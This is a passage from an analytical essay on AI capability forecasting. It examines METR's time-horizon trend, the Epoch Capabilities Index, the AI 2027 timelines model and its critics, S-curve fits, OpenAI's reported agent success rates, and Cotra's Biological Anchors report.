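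An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. Suppose METR is right about half-hour tasks but overestimates eight-hour tasks by a factor of two. A model series that seemed to go from half an hour to eight hours in sixteen months would have reached only four hours, so its doubling time would be five and a third months rather than four. The same mistake would change the slope of the whole chart by only about 8%, because METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or thirteen doublings, and the mistake removes one of them. The evidence for rapid growth since 2019 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a recent change in its rate.

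### What a longer horizon means

*How to game the METR plot* casts doubt on reading the chart as a record of AI working on ever longer projects. If METR can calculate a model's horizon from its overall success rate, the model could in principle fail short tasks and solve long ones instead without changing its horizon. The horizon would then be like a reading age, which converts a pupil's total mark into a familiar unit. This conversion is reasonable if task length predicts difficulty, but useless otherwise.

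Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems, replacing the straight-line relationship between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Their estimates did better than the standard method on all twelve measures of predictive accuracy they used. Human time was a good guide to difficulty across the whole set of tasks, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

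Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI system an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores happen to be almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the corrected horizons are. METR's line may therefore track ability on this set of tasks well, even where it measures task length poorly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, since release dates play no part in the fitting. They question the labels on the vertical axis and whether the relationship between human time and difficulty will hold for longer tasks. The present set stops at about 30 hours. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that, so a forecaster who extends the line to a year of human work is extrapolating the conversion between time and difficulty as well as the growth.

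The conversion differs greatly or fails in other kinds of work. The METR note reports that horizons for mathematics are close to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Its author put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time humans need for a task barely predicted whether models succeeded at understanding video, and a later study that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically useful tasks. There is therefore no single "AI time horizon", and the chart shows the horizon for software.

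Even within software, the tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses METR's own list of differences to argue that the chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program must be able to score every task, which rules out many questions of judgement. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR based its human completion times on a small, biased sample of its peers.

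Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because a chart of success on tidy tasks can still show that models are improving quickly at them, and such tasks are part of AI research. But he is right that the unit is easy to misread. The METR note makes the same point about projects lasting months, most of which require collaboration, whereas every task in the long set is self-contained. METR has no tasks that would show whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with the feedback that a manager gives a human employee.

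*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that AI capability has no unit that always represents the same difference, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If this is correct, a straight line on METR's chart does not establish that AI improves at a steady rate, because plotting the same models in other units would bend the line.

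Lewis's objection weakens the extrapolation more than the record of past results. Changing the units can bend the trend line, but it doesn't change the order of the models or the dates on which they appeared. A forecaster could still note when the horizon passed one hour and eight hours. But to predict when it will pass a month, the forecaster has to assume that growth will be steady in these particular units, and a straight line in other units would give a different date.

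### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The ECI avoids human times altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, designed the underlying method. Their formula for the score of a model m on a benchmark b is

score = σ(a_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate all these values together by finding the ones that best fit the recorded scores. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

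An invented example shows how this links models that did not all take the same tests. Suppose a_b is 1 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 50% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one, while model B scores 88% and 50%. These results fit if the harder benchmark is two units more difficult and B is two units more capable than A. Suppose model C takes only the harder test and scores 88%. C must then be two units more capable than B and four more than A, although A might score almost nothing on tests hard enough to challenge C.

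ECI points have no natural unit because the formula doesn't fix the scale's zero or step size. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every a_b. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of everyday language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. GPT-5's score is about two-thirds higher, but that ratio depends on where the zero is set, so it doesn't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is. Epoch AI rescales the numbers in its published index to make them easier to read.

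To make the scores easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's horizons. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. Their formula converts GPT-5's score into a horizon of about three hours, close to METR's estimates. The two methods use different tasks and different mathematics, yet they rank models in much the same order and show similar trends. This agreement makes it unlikely that the growth is an accident of METR's 228 tasks, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that both methods share. Like METR's tasks, most of the benchmarks in the index have clear questions and checkable answers.

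The choice of benchmarks can affect the index's slope. The set that Ho and colleagues used probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, where models have improved quickly. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its subject's weight, even though no model had answered a new question. A single number also doesn't show specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company that concentrates on what the benchmarks test will raise its models' index scores faster than their general usefulness. Forecasters who convert ECI points into hours of human work carry this error into the time horizon.

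### Longer and more open-ended tests

METR tried to fix some of these problems in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, evaluated publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a set with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The new tasks ease the shortage of long tasks. But their lengths are estimates, so the uncertainty about human times is probably greatest at the task lengths the newest models have now reached.

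Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than human graders at grading philosophical arguments. A plausible cause of the difference is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, works best where a computer can check success at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the result may be unclear for months.

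A trial on complete research projects had a similar outcome. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes how a Princeton team and its partners asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions. The team gave the questions to AI agents, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but they soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent.

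Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, the AI failed at choosing and revising a plan, which tests with fixed instructions hardly measure. The results limit what a forecaster can infer from METR's trend for checkable tasks, though they do not change the trend itself, because they leave open whether judgement lags behind but improves at the same rate, or improves more slowly.

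### Success on AI companies' own work

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents complete the tasks their researchers actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September report, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks requiring two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the type of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. By broad category, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

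These rates are far below what benchmark horizons would suggest. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculated in November that agents could complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Google had published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's horizons were 33 times higher for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times higher for Google (roughly six hours). Naam adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

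METR's formula allows a rough check on the OpenAI figure. Each band of lengths is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), and the curve is drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month. The last two columns of the table are calculated from this curve and were not reported by OpenAI.

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
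|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's figure, though partly by luck. He started from the published data and raised OpenAI's number to allow for failures that were not the agent's fault, caused by ambiguous or impossible assignments and by errors in the agent's tools. This adjustment makes AI look better, so it narrows the gap he is arguing for. If one assignment in ten were impossible, the 80% horizon in the rough calculation would rise from 16 minutes to 26, but benchmark estimates would still be about 20 times too high.

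Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting human time. METR times skilled people who have not seen the problem before. A specialist who already knows the code can be much faster, by up to ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. An assignment OpenAI counts as 30 minutes of work might therefore be a five-hour task on METR's scale. If the difference is a full factor of ten, untidy assignments and stricter judges would have to explain only about a threefold gap at OpenAI. The benchmark side is also uncertain. Naam extended METR's horizons to newer models by counting five ECI points as one doubling, so an error of five points would change the gap by a factor of two.

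Defenders of trend extrapolation can reply that a constant gap only delays the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, horizons in real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam accepts this arithmetic and points out that even a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings. His claim that the gap is widening therefore matters more than the 33 or the 41, because a fixed delay can't correct a forecast if the gap keeps growing. If horizons in real work doubled every eight months while benchmark horizons doubled every four, the same catch-up would take 40 months, and getting from 16 minutes to a working month of 167 hours would take more than six years instead of about three.

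OpenAI's published rates do not show clearly whether the gap is widening. In the table, the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, which supports Naam. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in that time, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than the benchmarks. The two differ because success rose nearly as many percentage points on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. However, both bands start at two hours or more, so an 80% horizon of 16 minutes lies far outside them and depends heavily on the slope between two points. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, and it would have grown as fast as the 50% horizon. Naam's estimate should be steadier because he used a fuller monthly series, but he measured the widening over only four months. Google published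 data for only one period, so its figures cannot show a trend.

The assignments may also have changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise in success could reflect which tasks researchers choose to hand over. If researchers learn to stop assigning tasks that agents tend to fail, success rates overstate the improvement. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks during the year, and harder assignments within each range of task lengths would hide some of the improvement. To measure the improvement in agents alone, a company would have to run each new model on the same sample of real tasks, with the same people judging the results.

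## From a trend line to a date: the shape of the curve and the finishing level

Even perfectly measured time horizons would not be enough to produce a date. A forecaster also has to decide how fast the horizon will double, whether the doubling time will shrink or grow, and how long a horizon AI needs for the work in question. People who accept the same METR chart make these choices differently, and their dates can be decades apart.

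### Growth rates and the dates they give

METR's doubling times differ mainly because they cover different models. For models released from 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision of the method, reports a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Later estimates are close to four months. Kokotajlo and colleagues used 4 to 4.5 months in the spring, after adding Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to their data. A commenter on their update calculated 125 days for the 80% horizon.

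A short window describes current methods better than a long one, but it contains fewer models and depends more on the newest ones, whose horizons are the least certain. In March, METR (2026) corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and found that other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. A 35% cut removes about 0.6 of a doubling. The two years from the start of 2024 contain about eight doublings at the 89-day rate, so removing 0.6 from the end would lengthen the doubling time only to about 96 days, a much smaller change than the choice of window makes.

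The starting point for turning these rates into dates is METR's spring 2026 estimate of a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A work-month of 167 hours is about 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away. The table gives the waiting time in months from spring 2026. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

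| Horizon to reach | Doublings | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each | 4 months, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 | 12 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 49 | 21 |
| Three work-years | 8.6 | 25 | 34 | 60 | 24 |
| Ten work-years | 10.3 | 30 | 41 | 72 | 26 |
| Any finite length | – | no limit | no limit | no limit | under 40 |

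At the three constant rates, the horizon reaches one work-year around the end of 2027, in the summer of 2028 or in the spring of 2030. The starting point matters less than the rate. At four months per doubling, starting from the low end of METR's interval for Mythos (8.5 hours) would make each date about four months later, and starting from the high end (55 hours) would make it about seven months earlier. Requiring 80% reliability has a larger effect, because Mythos's 80% horizon of just over 3 hours is 9.3 doublings short of a work-year. At four months per doubling, the wait grows from 28 months to 37.

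If growth returned to the old seven-month doubling time, the forecast dates would still be earlier than before, because models got ahead of the old trend line while growth was fast. METR's original paper extrapolated to a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 16 hours, seven-month doublings reach that level in spring 2028. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, predicts this kind of temporary burst. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small part of their computing power, but they cannot once it uses a large part. By the post's calculation, two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of seven-month doublings would, a head start of about two years. If horizons doubled every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that, they would reach the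 work-year level in late 2029.

### Why shrinking doublings matter so much

Suppose that the first doubling takes t₁ months and that each later one takes a fraction d of the time of the one before. The time for n doublings is then

t₁(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = t₁(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

If d is less than 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds t₁/(1 − d). If t₁ is four months and d is 0.9, that limit is 40 months. The horizon would be about 30,000 work-years after 36 months, and it would pass every longer length in the remaining four months.

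That limit doesn't depend on the present horizon or the finishing level. Raising the finishing level from one work-year to a thousand adds 40 months if every doubling takes four months, but only about 12 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A forecaster who assumes that doublings get faster therefore hardly needs to settle how capable AI must be, which is otherwise one of the hardest questions in the forecast.

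The forecast, however, depends heavily on the value of d. The horizon becomes infinite within 80 months if d is 0.95, and within 20 if it is 0.8. The next few models will not show which value is right, because the early parts of these curves look alike. Three doublings take 12 months at a constant rate and 10.8 months when d is 0.9. The two curves are only five weeks apart at that point, although the horizon always stays finite on the first and becomes infinite in under three and a half years on the second.

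### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The AI Futures Project allowed for progressively shorter doubling times in the timelines model it published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's 80% horizon. It gave 45% of the probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that get longer. Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the forecasters chose the 10% reduction because it seemed reasonable and made no allowance for being wrong about it.

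In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous writer and physicist, published a long critique of the model. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many different curves fit the past horizons well but lead to very different futures. It disagrees that this makes the model bad. It argues that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, such as whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

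Titotal also noticed that changing the starting horizon did not change the date at which the horizon became infinite, even if the model began at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. This follows from the formula for the limit, but it looks absurd. The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That removes the absurdity, but the model then needs an accurate doubling time at the present horizon, which is hard to get. The forecasters' own estimate was 4.5 months in April 2025, 5.5 to 6 months that December, and 4 to 4.5 months in the spring update. At those rates, the seven doublings from 16 hours to a work-year would take about 31, 40 and 30 months.

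When titotal ran the model backwards, it reproduced earlier horizons badly. The forecasters traced most of the error to a bug in how their code estimated AI's contribution to research speed. Fixing the bug alone moved the median date by about nine months. The fix, together with other corrections prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. With the bug fixed, the version with shrinking doubling times matched the past much better, though the forecasters said they had been lucky because they had not checked this before publishing.

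The 27-month correction is nearly as large as the difference between the fastest and slowest constant rates in the table. It fixed errors in the calculation and did not reflect any change in the evidence about AI. The published probability ranges could not have covered such errors, because they described uncertainty about the model's inputs and assumed the code was right.

The group's newer model gives shrinking doublings even more weight. Lifland told AXRP that he puts about 90% on them, with a wide range for d, and the response to titotal gives d a median of 0.92. The newer model's dates are still later than the original's, largely because the original overestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. It assumed that researchers who work twice as fast make progress twice as fast, although discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The newer model also measures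 doublings against *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If investment slows, each doubling therefore takes longer even when it needs no more effective compute.

### The argument that the horizon must become infinite

The main argument that doubling times will shrink comes from METR's original paper. If an AGI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, its success rate doesn't fall below 80% at any task length, so its 80% horizon is infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate is finite on every date. So if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

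Some people object that any AI, however capable, will find some tasks too hard. The AI Futures Project replies that METR measures the horizon relative to people, so the AI only has to complete whatever people can complete. It imagines a human programmer sped up 100 times, who can make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary programmer needs for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can recognise a success. On a hard research problem, all 100 attempts could fail because of the same mistaken idea.

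Even if the argument is sound, it does not show when growth starts to exceed the exponential, so Lifland relies on a second argument for that. Long projects depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these improves at all long projects at once, whereas short tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge. Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of several jumps in task length before working out what his estimates implied for d. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing the latter with the jump from one to four years gave about 0.7. He did not consider this strong evidence. If he is right, most of the shortening will happen at task lengths that METR has not yet measured, so the past trend cannot test his claim.

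The curve that METR fits to each model offers a more direct test. In that curve, log₂ of the 50% horizon equals α/β, the model's overall ability divided by its penalty for longer tasks. If α rises steadily while β stays the same, the horizon grows exponentially. If β falls, the growth accelerates. With α fixed at 4.2, lowering β from 0.7 to 0.6 adds one doubling, but lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 adds three and a half. As β approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit.

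Lifland expects models' success curves to flatten in this way, but acknowledged to AXRP that this may not be happening yet. In its March analysis, METR found that a single value of β for all models predicted their success on held-out tasks better than separate values did. Estimates of β for individual models are very noisy, so a gradual flattening is still possible, but the growth measured so far shows little sign of the mechanism that would shorten doubling times.

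Varying d alone moves the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder between 2028 and 2050, according to METR's note on the limits of its method. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Lifland that someone with other intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland accepted that timeline forecasts will depend on intuition until people agree on a trend, how to extend it and what its levels mean.

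### The case for an S-curve

METR had also tried an S-curve and reported that the bend lay far in the future. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that the bend had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They claimed only that a slowdown fitted the data as well as exponential growth did, not that they had refuted exponential growth.

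The results depend on how the fit measures errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve predicts twice the true value for both a 4-minute horizon and a 160-minute one. The two errors are equal under METR's method. In minutes they are 4 and 160, and the square of the second is 1,600 times the square of the first. The S-curve therefore follows the last few models closely, and the first ones have almost no effect on it.

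Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. They concede that the comparison is unfair. METR did not choose its curve to minimise errors in minutes, and the S-curve has an extra adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues also measured both errors on the models they had used to fit the curves, so the smaller error is weak evidence that the S-curve would forecast better.

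The single S-curve soon failed as a forecast. A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the bend. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted bend with a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling was under five hours. METR then estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. METR had changed its task set in the meantime, but that explains little of the difference, because GPT-5's horizon on the new set was only about three hours. Astral Codex Ten put the fit first in its list of premature S-curves because of this failure.

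Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which could not be tested with the early 2026 results. In it, a system's horizon is the ability of the underlying language model multiplied by a boost from training it to reason step by step before answering. Each factor follows its own S-curve. In the fitted model, the bend for basic ability falls in November 2024 and the bend for reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

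The paper proves that a product of staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential while new curves keep starting, and that it flattens after the last one. This is a plausible explanation of how separate inventions could produce a smooth trend. But the model plateaus because it includes only two inventions. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast assumes no further breakthrough, and they leave it to others to judge whether one is likely.

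The evidence since July does not look like a plateau. GPT-6 Astra reportedly finished work on METR's newer and longer tasks that takes a person about a 40-hour week. The spring figure was 16 hours, so this is 1.3 doublings in roughly half a year, a pace between doubling times of four and seven months. But the newer tasks are different and their lengths are estimated, so the two figures cannot establish a growth rate. They are stronger evidence against a complete stop in mid-2026 than against a gradual slowdown.

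### Which curves predicted later models

Epoch AI's April study tested curves more fairly by scoring them on models they had not been fitted to. It compared eight curves, ranging from a constant rate of progress to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. For METR's horizons, the researchers fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict the horizons of later models. They then added the next model and repeated this. Their main score was the error over the following six months.

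Progress had sped up on three of four measures (the ECI, METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks). The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

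The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not trained models for such restricted conditions, but an acceleration may also have been hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that accelerated all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The faster doubling times may therefore not apply to the parts of AI research that are hard to check.

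For METR's horizon, the two straight lines mean that the doubling time changed once, when reasoning models arrived, and was roughly constant before and after. That favours the table's constant-rate columns over the one with a shrinking doubling time, but only slightly, because the accelerating curves did almost as well. The study did not include an S-curve, so it offers no comparison with Ge and colleagues. Its test also covers only six months, while the constant rates need 20 to 49 months to reach a work-year, so the trend could still depart from the best-performing curve before then.

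### How long a horizon is enough

There is even less evidence for the finishing level than for the shape of the curve. In the original *AI 2027* model, Lifland and his co-forecaster used the same data to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, but Lifland required an 80% horizon of ten years and his co-forecaster required a month and a half. The two levels are about 6.3 doublings apart, or 25 months at one doubling every four months.

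A one-month horizon is the lowest finishing level in common use. METR chose it for its headline extrapolation, which was about automating many software tasks, not replacing researchers. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that AI research might start to speed up substantially at a one-month horizon, but gives full automation of that research only about a 15% chance by the start of 2029. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that a six-month horizon would speed up companies' research about twofold. A one-month horizon therefore seems to mark the point where AI becomes a powerful assistant, and a forecaster who treats it as full automation skips the remaining steps.

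The case for a one-year horizon is that anyone who can carry a software or research project for that long has to plan it, recover from mistakes and abandon approaches that fail. An AI with the same ability could do much of what an AI company's engineers do. The case for several years is that METR's tasks are tidier than a company's work, so an AI needs a longer horizon on them to be as useful at a company. Naam's comparison in November gives a rough idea of how much longer. He found that 80% horizons on OpenAI's real tasks were 33 times shorter than benchmark estimates. At that ratio, if an automated coder needs a one-month horizon in real work, it would need about 5,500 hours on the benchmark scale, or nearly three work-years.

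In the spring, Kokotajlo instead lowered his required level from three years to one. Together with the new data and METR's revised method, this helped move his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower level brings the date forward by six months if every doubling takes four months, but by only three if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lowering the level is legitimate if a model does more useful work than its measured horizon suggests, but Kokotajlo was relying on his impression of the model. Naam's later figures suggest raising the level, provided that the factor of 33 still holds for much longer tasks.

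Some sceptics set the finishing level by how long people take to have important new ideas. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a forum post responding to METR's original paper, puts this at between a month and a whole PhD, and concludes that human-level AI might arrive between mid-2030 and 2040. Its author later added a note saying "It looks like I was wrong!" If a PhD takes five years of full-time work, or 10,000 hours, it is 9.3 doublings from the spring 2026 starting point. The trend would reach that level in 2029 at four months per doubling and in 2031 at seven, so even this demanding standard no longer gives a late date if the trend continues. The post's author also doubted that trying one engineering improvement after another would ever lead to AGI, in which case AI that does this faster would not get there either. This objection does not depend on task length.

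*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares the success rates of AI and people at each task length and uses the point where the two curves cross, instead of choosing a number of hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure in the title is equivalent to 3.7 million work-years, but it falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks as the professionals METR timed. The crossing point moves this much because the curves are nearly parallel, so a small change in either can shift it enormously. The projected date for reaching human level moves much less, from early to late 2026. It is now late 2026, and OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research assignments. Matching people on METR's tasks is evidently not enough to automate AI research.

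METR itself warns in a note against assigning effects to any horizon of months or years. It has not defined precisely which kinds of task belong in its set, so two reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends. Someone who writes "one year" on the axis is therefore partly choosing what counts as a year-long task.

The argument for infinite horizons makes the problem worse for AGI than for coding. If an AGI's horizon is infinite, no number of hours on METR's scale corresponds to AGI, and a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches it. A finite level can at most represent an earlier milestone, such as an automated coder. The AI Futures Project now uses horizon levels this way, to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

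## Forecasts from computing power, money and algorithms

Forecasters can extrapolate the inputs that produce capability scores, rather than the scores themselves, and estimate how much of those inputs transformative AI would need. Ho and colleagues extended their capability index in a straight line and projected that the best models of October 2028 would be ahead of those of 2025 by three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They warned that this projection may mislead because it ignores what drives the trend.

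These forecasts usually use effective compute as their input, as does the AI Futures Project's newer model. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Physical computing power is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which was about 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020. Algorithmic efficiency is the number of operations needed for a given result in some base year divided by the number needed now. If a company uses four times as many operations as last year, and better methods mean the same result takes a third as many, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

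### The Biological Anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is the best-known forecast of this kind. Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could first afford to train a single model whose copies would amount to transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report, she estimated separately how many operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms and when someone could pay for them.

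For the first part, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computing is enough. *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the report, gives the brain's speed as roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a wide margin of error. What counts as the brain's training is less clear, so she weighted six possible answers, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What it takes as the requirement | Median number of operations | Weight |
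|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a network with the brain's processing power, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training one with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short, horizon of 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short, horizon of 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
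| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The horizon length is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. A million seconds is about 12 days, and a billion is about 32 years. Cotra named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

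The medians include her own adjustments. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, but she set the lifetime anchor ten thousand times higher. She did so because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and because a very low requirement would have made it quite likely that AI systems of the time were already transformative.

For the second part, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. These assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

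### What went wrong with the date

Scott Alexander's post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's growth assumptions with later measurements, which he took from John Crox's 2025 report card on a related model by Tom Davidson. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computing were close, which Alexander considers impressive. But she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. Physical computing power for training grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year.

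Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how many operations it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times fewer, which means the number halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim at it as directly as they can at a narrow benchmark. Alexander explains that the benchmark in fact understated progress. Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements. Even before Cotra's adjustment, the paper's rate was only 1.7-fold a year. Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other main component.

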